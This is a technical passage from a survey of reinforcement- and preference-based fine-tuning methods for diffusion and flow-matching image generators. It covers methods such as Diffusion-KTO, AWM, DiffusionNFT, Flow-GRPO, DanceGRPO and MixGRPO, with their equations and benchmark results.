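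$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{ref}} + g\,(\epsilon_{\text{DPO}} - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}).$$

Light fine-tuning is then enough, because $g$ can amplify a small change. A contrastive variant trains one network on preferred images and another on rejected ones, both with the ordinary denoising loss. It then uses the difference between their predictions as the guidance. This avoids the problem in the worked example because neither network has to become worse at denoising.

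On Stable Diffusion XL, the average win rates were 65.2% for Diffusion-DPO, 70.3% for PGD and 70.8% for the contrastive variant. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, PGD did no better than Diffusion-DPO (63.7% against 63.8%), while the contrastive variant reached 68.8%. PGD doubles the sampling time, although its developers trained a single network to imitate the contrastive variant's combined prediction.

### Single images and lists

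A comparison needs two images for the same prompt, but many websites collect likes and dislikes for single images. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues, 2024) introduced Diffusion-KTO to use such labels. The name comes from Kahneman and Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point.

Let $s = B(e_{\text{ref}} - e_\theta)$ measure how much better than the reference network the trained network denoises an image. Let $y$ be +1 for a liked image and −1 for a disliked one. With the ELBO approximation, the method maximises

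$$\mathbb{E}\,\sigma\big(y\,(s - s_0)\big),$$

where the reference point $s_0$ is the average of $s$ over unrelated images in the batch, or zero if that average is negative. Li and colleagues started from D3PO's formula for action values, so their derivation also lacks the value of the starting latent.

The main practical difference from DPO is how strongly each image affects training. DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the model ranks badly. This method instead weights each image by the slope of the logistic curve, which is highest at zero and fades in both directions. An image with $y(s - s_0) = -5$ gets a weight of 0.007, where DPO would give a pair with the same score 0.993. Nearly ignoring the image is right if its label is wrong. On two-dimensional toy data, Li and colleagues also tried a utility function that behaves like DPO's loss. The resulting model avoided the bad region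 so strongly that it missed the good one as well.

Training on Pick-a-Pic v2 used 237,530 liked and 690,538 disliked images. These labels came from comparisons between images rather than judgements of single images, and an image counted as liked if it had won at least one comparison. In a study with 300 human judgements on 100 prompts, people preferred the resulting model to the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 75% of comparisons, to ordinary training on preferred images in 72%, and to Diffusion-DPO in 69%. The advantage over training on preferred images is hard to reconcile with Kang and colleagues' table, where scoring networks ranked that method higher.

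In D3PO's hand experiment, a group of seven images that all had deformed hands could not be used to make preference pairs. Diffusion-KTO learns from labels on single images, so it could use all seven as disliked examples.

Other methods use more information per prompt instead of less. Pick-a-Pic often has several images for the same prompt, and splitting them into pairs hides how they compare as a group. Diffusion LPO trains on the ranking of the whole list. Diffusion LAIR, Wang and colleagues' method, also uses the sizes of the reward gaps. A reward model scores the $N$ images for a prompt, and each image gets the weight

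$$a_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}} - \frac{1}{N},$$

where $\tau$ controls how much the best image stands out. The weights add up to zero. With $s_i$ now a suitably scaled improvement in denoising error, the loss is

$$L_{\text{LAIR}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\sum_{i=1}^N a_i s_i + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N s_i^2\right].$$

The squared term gives every image a finite target, $s_i = N a_i/(2\lambda)$. If three images have softmax shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and $\lambda = 1$, the targets are 0.25, −0.05 and −0.20. Training still pushes the network to denoise the worst image less well than before, but only by a fixed amount.

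Wang and colleagues report these scores for Stable Diffusion 1.5:

| Training | ImageReward | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.165 | 42.4% |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.354 | 43.3% |
| Diffusion-KTO | 0.594 | not reported |
| Diffusion LAIR | 0.811 | 51.4% |

The gains over Diffusion-DPO were much smaller on Stable Diffusion XL, where ImageReward rose from 1.066 to 1.104 and GenEval from 57.2% to 59.2%. LAIR also had an advantage in the comparison because it was trained on PickScore's ratings, while the other methods used the original human choices. A reward model trained on hundreds of thousands of choices gives more consistent labels than a single person does. When Wang and colleagues kept only the identity of PickScore's top-rated image, the ImageReward score was still 0.780, so most of the benefit came from knowing which image was best and only a little from the sizes of the gaps between ratings.

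### Advantage Weighted Matching

Methods that train on stored images can't correct mistakes that appear only after training has changed the model. To correct those, the model has to generate new images and learn from their scores. DDPO does this with recorded denoising paths, but adding fresh noise to the finished images also works.

Advantage Weighted Matching (AWM), from Xue and colleagues, generates 24 images for each prompt with any sampler, scores them, and turns the scores into advantages relative to the group's average. It then discards everything except the finished images. The experiments used flow-matching models, which mix image and noise in simple proportions, $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t\epsilon$ with $t$ between 0 and 1, and learn to predict the velocity $\epsilon - x_0$. When each batch serves for only one update, the loss amounts to

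$$L_{\text{AWM}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[A(x_0, c)\,\big\|v_\theta(x_t, t, c) - (\epsilon - x_0)\big\|^2\Big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[w(t)\,\big\|v_\theta(x_t, t, c) - v_{\text{ref}}(x_t, t, c)\big\|^2\Big].$$

The first term is the pre-training loss multiplied by the advantage. It moves the prediction towards the velocity of good images and away from that of bad ones. When the advantage is negative, this term alone would reward unlimited errors, as in the worked example. The second term therefore keeps the network close to a reference, which here is a running average of the network's own recent weights.

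Xue and colleagues prove that when the model being updated is the one that generated the images, this update and DDPO's point in the same direction on average at each noise level. The proof assumes that adding noise to finished images gives the same pairs of neighbouring noisy images as the sampler does. This is true for a perfect denoiser with infinitely small steps, but only approximately true in practice.

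AWM should learn faster because it trains on the clean target instead of DDPO's noisier one. If DDPO's target is the image at noise level $s$, just below $t$, Xue and colleagues' theorem gives its extra variance for each number in the latent:

$$\kappa(s, t) = \frac{(1-t)^2 s^2}{t^2\big(t^2(1-s)^2 - s^2(1-t)^2\big)}.$$

The formula is zero at $s = 0$ and grows as $s$ approaches $t$. Two neighbouring images on a path are almost identical, so a direction computed from the small difference between them consists mostly of the noise the sampler added. At $t = 0.5$, the extra variance is 3.2 with ten evenly spaced steps and 48 with 100, which is modest for short paths and severe for long ones. These figures are for each network call, and an update that uses every step of a path should cancel much of the noise by averaging over many independent draws.

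The measured speedups over Flow-GRPO, a policy gradient on recorded paths, are large. OCR is a reward for legible text in the image:

| Model and reward | Flow-GRPO: score, GPU-hours | AWM: score, GPU-hours | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, OCR | 0.89, 416 | 0.92, 22 | 19× |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 23.01, 956 | 23.11, 28 | 35× |
| FLUX, OCR | 0.95, 344 | 0.95, 40 | 8.5× |
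| FLUX, PickScore | 23.08, 339 | 23.08, 50 | 6.8× |

AWM scored 0.985 on GenEval, compared with 0.95 for Flow-GRPO. Xue and colleagues report in their results table that AWM matched Flow-GRPO's score 16.5 times faster, but they give the speedup as 8 times in a figure caption in the same paper.

Lower variance can't be the only cause of AWM's 7- to 35-fold speedup on large models. AWM also sampled without guidance, which halves the network calls per step, used a more advanced sampler with 14 steps, and trained on only six noise levels per image. Xue and colleagues tested the effect of the target by itself only in pre-training on small images, and nobody has yet measured how much of the speedup it explains.

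### DiffusionNFT

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, handle bad images differently. They first convert each score into a number between 0 and 1,

$$r = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\text{clip}\left(\frac{r_{\text{raw}} - \text{mean for the prompt}}{Z},\, -1,\, 1\right),$$

with $Z$ a scaling constant. An average image gets 0.5. From the network $v_{\text{old}}$ that generated the images and the network $v_\theta$ in training, they then build two blends:

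$$v_\theta^+ = (1-b)\,v_{\text{old}} + b\,v_\theta, \qquad v_\theta^- = (1+b)\,v_{\text{old}} - b\,v_\theta.$$

With $b = 1$, $v_\theta^+$ is the trained network itself and $v_\theta^-$ is its mirror image on the other side of the old network. Writing $v = \epsilon - x_0$ for the usual target, the loss is

$$L_{\text{NFT}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[r\,\|v_\theta^+ - v\|^2 + (1-r)\,\|v_\theta^- - v\|^2\Big].$$

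Both terms are ordinary squared errors with positive weights. A bad image pulls the mirror image towards its velocity, and this pushes the real network the other way. Setting the derivative to zero for a single noisy image gives the prediction that minimises its loss:

$$v_\theta = v_{\text{old}} + \frac{2r-1}{b}\,(v - v_{\text{old}}).$$

Suppose the old network predicts 1, the image's own velocity is 1.4 and $b = 1$. A perfect image with $r = 1$ moves the target to 1.4, an average one leaves it at 1, and the worst one moves it to 0.6. With $b = 0.1$, the worst image would move it to −3, so a small $b$ makes training faster but less stable. The target is always finite, whereas AWM without its penalty would keep increasing the error on a bad image without limit. At the start of a round, the two methods have the same gradient apart from time weights, with $b(2r-1)$ as the advantage, but they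 differ in how they restrain the network once it has moved.

Zheng and colleagues also report that their method trains 3 to 25 times faster than Flow-GRPO in running time across four rewards. On GenEval, it raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.24 to 0.98 within about 1,000 updates, while Flow-GRPO needed more than 5,000 to reach 0.95. The starting score is low because they switched guidance off. With guidance, the untuned model scores 0.63, so some of the early gain only restores what guidance normally provides. The tuned model doesn't need guidance, which halves the computation per image.

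They argue, without relying on a variance theorem, that the method is fast because it avoids the errors of likelihood estimates, keeps the network consistent with the noising process it was built on, and can learn from better images since it works with any sampler. In their tests, deterministic samplers led to higher rewards than noisy ones, especially on PickScore, which is sensitive to leftover noise. Xue and colleagues found almost no difference between the two kinds of sampler with AWM, perhaps because they used a more accurate noisy sampler.

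The method needs bad images as well as good ones. When Zheng and colleagues removed the second term and trained only on good images, the reward collapsed almost at once. This is surprising because language models learn fairly well from good examples alone, and reward-weighted regression, which also has no negative weights, at least improved Stable Diffusion in the DDPO experiments.

Training was also sensitive to how quickly the image-generating network's weights were updated to match the trained network's. Copying the weights after every round gave fast early progress, but training then collapsed. Using a very slow moving average of the weights made training impractically slow. Updating quickly at first and more slowly later worked best. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) has since extended the method to generators that predict an average velocity over a time interval, which lets them make an image in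 very few steps.

### Comparison with recorded paths

| | Recorded paths | Stored images with fresh noise | New images with fresh noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | DDPO, D3PO | Diffusion-DPO, Diffusion-KTO | AWM, DiffusionNFT |
| What the code keeps | Every latent on the path | Finished images and labels | Finished images and scores |
| Sampler | Must add noise | Irrelevant | Any |
| Noise levels per image in one pass | Usually all 20 to 50 steps | 1 | A few |
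| Probability of the image | Unbiased gradient for the current model | ELBO or a similar stand-in | ELBO or none |

Training on finished images with fresh noise saves little memory compared with training on recorded denoising paths, because the saved latents are tiny and both approaches can keep activations for one noise level at a time. Diffusion-DPO needs two sets of activations, because its loss depends jointly on the preferred and rejected images.

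Fresh noise also removes the complication that guidance causes for policy gradients, because the training code adds the noise and therefore has its exact value.

Each update takes much less compute, but a whole training run may not. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, one visit to a stored pair takes 8 forward passes, 6 for the trainable network and 2 for the reference. D3PO uses about 200 for each human choice, 160 to train on 20 steps and 40 to generate the images. But Kang and colleagues' runs visited about 2 million pairs, or 16 million forward passes in total. D3PO's largest experiment used 40,000 choices, which comes to 8 million forward passes, or 16 million with guidance. Training on stored images therefore has no advantage in total compute in this comparison. It avoids the wait for people to judge new images in every round, but it needs far more labels.

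The online methods save compute because they can sample quickly, skip guidance and train on a few noise levels per image. But they need a score for every new image, so in practice they depend on a reward model or an automatic test, as DDPO does. Stored pairs are the only source here that can include choices people made years ago about another model's images. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* notes that pairs from a model close to the one being trained are still preferable, because the preferences learned from them are more reliable for the images the trained model makes.

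## Adapting step-by-step training to flow-matching models

Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX and many other recent image and video generators are flow-matching models, which usually sample without adding noise. DDPO can't train a noiseless sampler. Advantage Weighted Matching and DiffusionNFT avoid the problem by training on finished images. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025), both from May 2025, instead add noise during sampling, so nearly everything in DDPO carries over.

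### Why deterministic steps leave nothing to train

At noise level $t$, a flow-matching network predicts a velocity, and the sampler takes a step of size $h$ towards the clean image:

$$x_{t-h} = x_t - h\,v_\theta(x_t, t, c).$$

This step has only one possible outcome, so the log-density whose gradient DDPO follows doesn't exist.

A deterministic sampler also prevents exploration. It always makes the same image from a given starting noise, so training can't test whether a different step would improve the image. Different starting noises do give different images, but the model doesn't choose the noise, so a policy gradient has no action to make more likely.

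### Adding noise without changing the distribution

Flow-GRPO starts from the deterministic sampler and constructs its noisy twin, which has the same distribution of images at each noise level.

Noise by itself would spread the latents out too far, so the sampler also needs a correction that pulls them back. Let $p_t$ be the density of latents at noise level $t$. Fresh noise of strength $\sigma_t$ changes this density at the rate $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma_t^2\nabla^2 p_t$, and an extra drift $u$ changes it at the rate $-\nabla\cdot(u\,p_t)$. The two cancel if

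$$u = \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma_t^2\,\nabla\log p_t(x_t).$$

The drift therefore pushes each latent towards regions of higher density. The network doesn't output $\nabla\log p_t$, but it is easy to compute from the velocity. Since $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t\epsilon$ and the velocity estimates $\epsilon - x_0$, the predicted noise is

$$\hat\epsilon_\theta = x_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta(x_t, t, c), \qquad \nabla\log p_t(x_t) \approx -\frac{\hat\epsilon_\theta}{t}.$$

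Taking a finite step gives the update formula:

$$x_{t-h} = x_t - h\,v_\theta - \frac{h\sigma_t^2}{2t}\,\hat\epsilon_\theta + \sigma_t\sqrt{h}\,z, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

(Liu and colleagues write the middle terms with plus signs because their time step is negative during generation. He, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Neighbor GRPO*, write them with minus signs, as here.)

The correction term removes some of the predicted noise to compensate for the fresh noise. Suppose $t = 0.5$, $h = 0.1$, $\sigma_t = 0.7$ and the network predicts the noise perfectly. After the step, the noise in the latent should have a standard deviation of 0.4, which is what the deterministic step leaves. Adding fresh noise without the correction would raise it to 0.457. The correction lowers the old noise to 0.351, which brings the total to 0.415. The remaining excess disappears as the steps become shorter.

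Everything in the formula except $z$ is fixed once $x_t$ is known, so the step is a Gaussian with variance $\sigma_t^2 h$ and a mean $\mu_\theta$ equal to the first three terms. A step of the standard diffusion sampler has the same form, so the training code can again save the latents and work through them one at a time.

Flow-GRPO sets $\sigma_t = a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$, which adds a lot of noise early in sampling and almost none near the end. The formula is infinite at $t = 1$, so the code needs a finite value for the first step. On a text-rendering task, the reward rose slowly with $a = 0.1$ and fastest with $a = 0.7$. Raising $a$ to 1.0 did not help further, and much larger values degraded the images so much that every reward was zero and training failed.

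### Group-relative advantages

The "GRPO" in these names stands for group relative policy optimization, a method that DeepSeek developed for training language models on mathematics. It generates a group of $G$ outputs for the same prompt and measures each reward against the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

This replaces both DDPO's running average and the second network that DPOK trains to predict rewards. Flow-GRPO uses groups of 24 images, but four are enough for an example. Suppose the prompt asks for a sign that says "STRAWBERRY". Flow-GRPO's text reward is 1 minus the number of character edits needed to correct the text, divided by the length of the target, with a minimum of zero. The target has ten letters, so four images that need 0, 1, 2 and 5 edits score as follows:

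| Edits needed | Reward | Minus the mean (0.8) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | −0.3 | −1.60 |

Training makes every step that produced the first two images more likely and every step that produced the last image less likely. The third image has no effect, although most of its text is right.

Dividing by the standard deviation puts easy and hard prompts on the same scale, but it magnifies trivial differences. If the rewards were 0.81, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.79, the advantages would be 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. A gap of 0.02, which could easily be an error in the reward model, would count for as much as the difference between legible and garbled text. If all four rewards are equal, the group provides no gradient. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *OP-GRPO* that this often happens on hard tasks where every image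 fails.

Bu, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGRPO*, object that the best of several bad images still gets a positive advantage. They add a second advantage, which compares each reward with a running average over all prompts. On its own, this could penalize a good image for a hard prompt, which is the problem that DDPO's per-prompt averages solved. To reduce that risk, AdaGRPO generates one deterministic image for each of several candidate prompts, then trains on the prompt whose image has the reward closest to the running average. In their preliminary test, prompts of medium difficulty worked better than random ones, while the hardest prompts gave almost no benefit and the easiest made the model much worse.

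### The objective

With these advantages, Flow-GRPO maximises DDPO's clipped objective, averaged over the group and the steps, minus a KL penalty at every step. The fine-tuned and reference models add the same amount of noise, so the penalty depends only on the difference between their velocities:

$$\mathrm{KL}_t = \frac{\|\mu_\theta - \mu_{\text{ref}}\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2 h} = \frac{h}{2}\left(\frac{1}{\sigma_t} + \frac{\sigma_t(1-t)}{2t}\right)^2\|v_\theta - v_{\text{ref}}\|^2.$$

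The penalty for a given change in velocity varies along the path. With $a = 0.7$ and equal step sizes, it is nine times as large at $t = 0.1$ as at $t = 0.5$, so it restrains changes to fine detail more than changes to layout.

Liu and colleagues found that training with the KL penalty takes longer but reaches about the same reward. DanceGRPO leaves it out because Xue and colleagues saw little difference without it. The penalty has become less popular, which He and colleagues attribute to the very tight clipping limit that many of these methods use, often $10^{-4}$, which already keeps each update small. But clipping only limits the distance from the model that generated the latest images. Over hundreds of rounds, the model can still move far from the original, which the KL penalty discourages.

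### Ten steps in training, forty in use

Generating images takes much of the training time, so Liu and colleagues cut the number of denoising steps from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's usual 40. Training with 10 steps was just over four times as fast on all three of their tasks and reached the same final reward. Training with 5 brought no consistent further gain and was sometimes slower. They ran these comparisons without the KL penalty.

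The ten-step images are visibly worse, with shifted colours and blurred details, partly because the update formula leaves too much noise. With ten equal steps and $a = 0.7$, the step from $t = 0.2$ to $t = 0.1$ leaves noise with a standard deviation of 0.131 instead of 0.1, an excess of 31%. With 40 steps, the excess at the same point is under 1%.

Such flaws do little harm because the advantages are relative. If every image in a group is equally blurred, subtracting the mean reward removes the blur's effect, and the image with the right number of giraffes still gets the highest advantage. The effect of training also has to carry over to noise levels that the ten steps skip. It probably does so because the same weights are used at every level, as DRaFT's experiments with the last few steps suggested.

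A quarter as many steps take about a quarter of the time, which accounts for nearly all of the measured gain. This explanation is simpler than Liu and colleagues' suggestion that the low-quality samples themselves speed up training.

### Gains in composition and text

Flow-GRPO's main test was GenEval. These are the scores of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium before and after training:

| Task | Before | After |
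|---|---|---|
| One object | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Two objects | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Counting | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Colours | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Position | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Matching colours to objects | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Overall | 0.63 | 0.95 |

In a separate run, text-rendering accuracy rose from 59% to 92%. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) counts more than 200 papers that followed Flow-GRPO, but it mistakenly attributes the rise from 63% to 95% to text rendering.

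The GenEval model trained on prompts from the benchmark's own templates, with a reward that used the same kind of object detection, so a high score was expected. Tests on unfamiliar prompts are more informative. On 20 kinds of object absent from training, the overall score rose from 0.64 to 0.90. After training on groups of two to four objects, the model drew five or six correctly 48% of the time, up from 13%. On T2I-CompBench++, whose prompts are quite different from GenEval's, the score for placing objects relative to one another rose from 0.285 to 0.545, while the texture score fell slightly.

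Liu and colleagues also compared Flow-GRPO with reward-weighted regression, DPO and ordinary training on the best image of each group. Flow-GRPO performed best, followed by DPO on newly generated images. The comparison slightly favours Flow-GRPO, because the other methods updated the model that generated their images only once every 40 training steps.

### DanceGRPO

DanceGRPO makes the same conversion and applies it to both diffusion and flow-matching models. All images for a prompt start from the same noise, so they differ only because of the noise the sampler adds. When Xue and colleagues gave each video its own starting noise, training became unstable and led to reward hacking. DanceGRPO also skips a random 40% of the steps during weight updates.

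When there are several rewards, DanceGRPO normalises each one within the group before adding up the advantages, so that a reward with a large numerical range doesn't dominate the others. Combining rewards can help because training on only one can damage other abilities. Training FLUX on HPSv2.1, a later version of the human preference score, lowered its GenEval score from 0.659 to 0.561. Adding a reward for matching the prompt raised GenEval to 0.687, though HPSv2.1 improved less.

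DDPO had struggled with varied prompts, but DanceGRPO trained on more than 10,000 prompts. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, DanceGRPO raised the HPSv2.1 score from 0.239 to 0.365, compared with 0.297 for DDPO, 0.357 for ReFL and 0.241 for an online version of DPO. ReFL scored nearly as high, but it needs a differentiable reward and, for video, a lot of memory.

Policy gradient methods had not produced results like these on video before. On HunyuanVideo, a text-to-video model, an automatic score for motion quality rose from 1.37 to 3.85 and one for visual quality rose from 4.51 to 7.03. These scores came from the reward model used in training, so they probably overstate the improvement viewers would see. Human artists did prefer the trained models in separate tests on images and videos. Training used 64 H800 GPUs for text-to-video, compared with 8 for Stable Diffusion.

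### Noise in a window of steps

DanceGRPO adds noise at every step, then trains on most of those steps. *MixGRPO* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2025) adds noise at only 4 of 25 steps and trains on those four. The other 21 are deterministic and need no probabilities. The window of noisy steps starts at the high-noise end of the path and moves one step towards the finished image every 25 updates.

They compared the methods on FLUX, using several reward models at once:

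| Method | Sampling steps | Steps trained | Seconds per update | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | – | 0.313 | 1.088 |
| DanceGRPO | 25 | 14 | 291 | 0.356 | 1.436 |
| DanceGRPO, fewer steps | 25 | 4 | 150 | 0.334 | 1.335 |
| MixGRPO | 25 | 4 | 149 | 0.369 | 1.645 |
| MixGRPO-Flash | 16 on average | 4 | 112 | 0.358 | 1.528 |
| MixGRPO-Flash, fixed window | 8 | 4 | 83 | 0.357 | 1.624 |

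MixGRPO's time saving comes entirely from training on fewer steps, because DanceGRPO takes just as long when it trains on four steps. Training on fewer steps doesn't explain MixGRPO's higher scores. MixGRPO adds noise only at the four steps being trained, and images for the same prompt share their starting noise, so every difference between them comes from those four steps. When DanceGRPO trains on four steps, most of the differences come from noise at the other 21, which adds variation to the reward that the trained steps did not cause.

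The Flash versions also save time on sampling. Deterministic steps can use a second-order solver, which stays accurate with larger steps. Li and colleagues use it only after the noisy window, because the added noise amplifies any earlier solver errors. When the window is fixed at the start of the path, nearly all the remaining steps can use this solver.

Training on HPSv2.1 alone gives a better test of whether the gain is real. With this setup, MixGRPO scored 1.396 on ImageReward, which it hadn't trained on, compared with 1.141 for DanceGRPO. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, MixGRPO clearly beat DiffusionNFT on HPSv2.1 (0.342 to 0.313), but the two were nearly equal on PickScore and ImageReward.

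### Reusing old images

All these methods discard their images after a few updates. OP-GRPO, by Zhang and colleagues, instead stores at most one high-reward denoising path per prompt, along with its step probabilities. In some groups, a stored path replaces one new image. The stored rewards shrink over time, so newer paths gradually replace older ones.

An older model sampled the stored path, so its gradient needs a correction. The obvious approach is to put the older model's density into the denominator of each step's ratio. Clipping would then measure how far the current model is from that older one, and this approach clipped over 40% of the stored samples. OP-GRPO leaves the step ratios alone and multiplies the path's whole contribution by one factor:

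$$\prod_{t}\frac{p_{\text{old}}(x_{t-h} \mid x_t, c)}{p_{\text{stored}}(x_{t-h} \mid x_t, c)}.$$

Here $p_{\text{old}}$ is the model that generated the group's new images, and $p_{\text{stored}}$ is the model that sampled the stored path. The share of clipped samples fell to 11.8%. The product becomes unreliable near the end of the path, where the steps add so little noise that a tiny shift in the mean greatly changes the density. OP-GRPO therefore keeps only the earlier part of the stored path and regenerates the last steps with the current model.

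On average, OP-GRPO reached Flow-GRPO's final scores in 34.2% of the training steps. After 1,020 steps on GenEval, it scored 0.88 to Flow-GRPO's 0.68, but their best scores were almost the same (0.96 and 0.95). The method reuses few images, so it saves little sampling per update. Most of the benefit must come from including a known successful image in groups that might otherwise have none.

Zhang and colleagues say that the correction makes the update unbiased. It corrects for the change in the model but not for the buffer keeping only the best paths, so successes still count for more than they should. This bias may be worth accepting on hard tasks. Using too many stored paths made training unstable and sometimes made it diverge.

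### Keeping the deterministic sampler

Neighbor GRPO moves all the randomness to the start. It creates a group of similar starting noises from a shared one, $\epsilon^*$:

$$\epsilon_i = \sqrt{1-s^2}\,\epsilon^* + s\,\delta_i, \qquad \delta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I),$$

with $s$ around 0.3, and runs the ordinary deterministic sampler from each. The result is a bundle of neighbouring paths with slightly different images. For training, the method picks one path as the anchor, recomputes one of its steps with the current network to get $x_t^\theta$, and assigns each path in the group a made-up probability:

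$$\pi_\theta(i) = \frac{e^{-\|x_t^i - x_t^\theta\|^2}}{\sum_k e^{-\|x_t^k - x_t^\theta\|^2}}.$$

The clipped objective uses these probabilities in place of step densities. Training raises the probability of a path with a good image by moving the anchor towards it, and lowers the probability of a path with a bad image by moving the anchor away. The sampler does not draw paths with these probabilities, so the method is closer to a contrastive loss than to a true policy gradient.

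Only the anchor needs a gradient, which saves computation. A group of 12 images would normally require 12 backward passes per step, but Neighbor GRPO works well with 4 anchors. Combined with a fast solver that takes 8 sampling steps, this cut the time per update on FLUX to 45 seconds, compared with 238 for DanceGRPO on the same hardware. A full run of 300 updates took about four hours on 32 H800 GPUs. Neighbor GRPO scored 1.640 on ImageReward, compared with 1.604 for MixGRPO and 1.306 for DanceGRPO. In a study with 46 people, users preferred its images to DanceGRPO's in 72% of comparisons and to MixGRPO's in 61%.

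In their speed comparison with Neighbor GRPO, He et al. list MixGRPO at 238 seconds per update with 14 training steps, but MixGRPO's default of 4 steps takes roughly half as long. Neighbor GRPO took 142 seconds with 25 sampling steps and all 12 anchors, so most of its speed advantage comes from using fewer anchors and a faster solver.

### Training with noise, sampling without it

People usually sample from the fine-tuned model without adding noise. But fine-tuning rewards only images from the noisy sampler and does nothing to keep the velocity consistent with $\nabla\log p_t$, so the two samplers can start to produce different distributions of images.

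Sheng and colleagues prove that the difference in reward between the noisy and deterministic samplers is bounded for smooth rewards, though the bound grows with the square of the noise scale when the noise is high. They also tracked the difference while training Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DDPO on PickScore. Before training, noisy sampling scored 0.16 higher on ImageReward. This difference had shrunk to 0.02 after 1,400 updates, but jumped to 0.56 when the reward collapsed soon afterwards. On PickScore, the difference barely changed before the collapse. When they trained FLUX with MixGRPO, the difference shrank to about zero, and with slightly more noise the deterministic sampler scored higher on ImageReward.

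Too much noise during training can damage the final images. Xue and colleagues report that noise levels above 0.3 in DanceGRPO sometimes left the trained model making noisy images, even when they evaluated it with a deterministic sampler. Flow-GRPO uses more noise than that for most of the path. It may avoid the problem because its noise fades towards the end, falling below 0.3 at about $t = 0.16$, while DanceGRPO seems to keep a constant level. Noise from the last steps stays in the image that the reward model scores, so the trained model may learn to produce or tolerate it.

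Flow-CPS, a later sampler, removes these artefacts. It replaces part of the predicted noise with fresh noise so that the total always matches the noise level, as in the samplers of Song, Meng and Ermon. When Li and colleagues used it in MixGRPO, all four preference scores improved slightly. ImageReward, for example, rose from 1.629 to 1.645.

### Use in released models

In May 2025, Xue and colleagues wrote that production models relied mostly on DPO and ReFL, because earlier policy-gradient methods had been unstable at large scale. Researchers at companies that build image and video generators helped develop the new methods, with Kuaishou researchers working on Flow-GRPO, ByteDance researchers on DanceGRPO and Tencent researchers on MixGRPO.

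Tencent's models provide the clearest connection between these methods and named releases. Li and colleagues applied MixGRPO to HunyuanImage-3.0, an 80-billion-parameter image model, using 512 GPUs, and report that training remained stable. They also applied it to the video model HunyuanVideo-1.5, where the reward rose further and more steadily than with Flow-GRPO. These experiments show that the method works on models of commercial size, but they don't establish that Tencent used it to train the weights it released.

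## Deciding which denoising steps deserve the credit

DDPO and Flow-GRPO give every step on a path the same advantage, and D3PO gives every step the same label. If a path includes a bad step but still ends well, training reinforces the bad step along with the good ones. In the earlier two-step chain, the path from 1 to 1.1 to 0.5 had an advantage of 0.75, and both steps received it even though the first moved away from the ideal value of zero.

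A fairer measure is how much a step changed the expected reward. Let $V(x_t)$ be the average final reward of the images that the current model would make from $x_t$. The step from $x_t$ to $x_{t-1}$ then earns

$$V(x_{t-1}) - V(x_t).$$

In the example, $V$ is −1 at the start, −1.13 after the first step and −0.25 at the end. The first step gets a credit of −0.13 and the last gets 0.88, which still add up to 0.75.

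With exact values, this credit gives the same average update as the ordinary policy gradient, but the update varies less because a step's credit no longer depends on the random outcomes of the other steps. Uniform credit therefore mainly slows training. In practice, $V$ is unknown for noisy latents because reward models score clean images.

### What early and late steps do

When Prabhudesai and colleagues switched off AlignProp's fine-tuned weights for part of sampling, early steps seemed to set the content and late steps the fine detail, though they showed this only with example images. There is a good reason to expect this order. Savani, Kveton and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models*, point out that natural images have most of their power in coarse patterns, while noise has equal power at every scale. If an image's power falls as $1/k^2$ with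 spatial frequency $k$, the ratio of signal to noise in a flow-matching model is

$$\text{SNR}_t(k) = \left(\frac{1-t}{t}\right)^2\frac{1}{k^2}.$$

A coarse pattern with $k = 1$ is as strong as the noise at $t = 0.5$. A pattern ten times finer doesn't match the noise's strength until $t = 0.09$, near the end of sampling.

### Comparing candidates from the same noisy image

TailorPO isolates the contribution of one step by comparing two candidates for $x_{t-1}$ that branch from the same $x_t$. *Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization* (Liang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a version with four candidates, called SPO. At each step, a preference model picks the best and worst candidates, and the diffusion model trains on that pair with the DPO loss. Sampling then continues from a random candidate.

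The preference model has to score noisy images. Liang and colleagues started from PickScore and trained it on human-labelled pairs, adding the same noise to both images and keeping the original label. The model also receives the noise level and works from a prediction of the clean image. At high noise this prediction is blurry, and the original label may no longer apply to what remains visible.

They therefore skipped the noisiest quarter of the range. These are PickScore results for Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose noise levels run from 0 to 1,000:

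| Noise levels used in training | PickScore |
|---|---|
| None | 20.53 |
| 0–250 | 20.61 |
| 250–500 | 20.60 |
| 500–750 | 20.43 |
| 0–750 | 21.43 |
| 0–1,000 | 19.77 |

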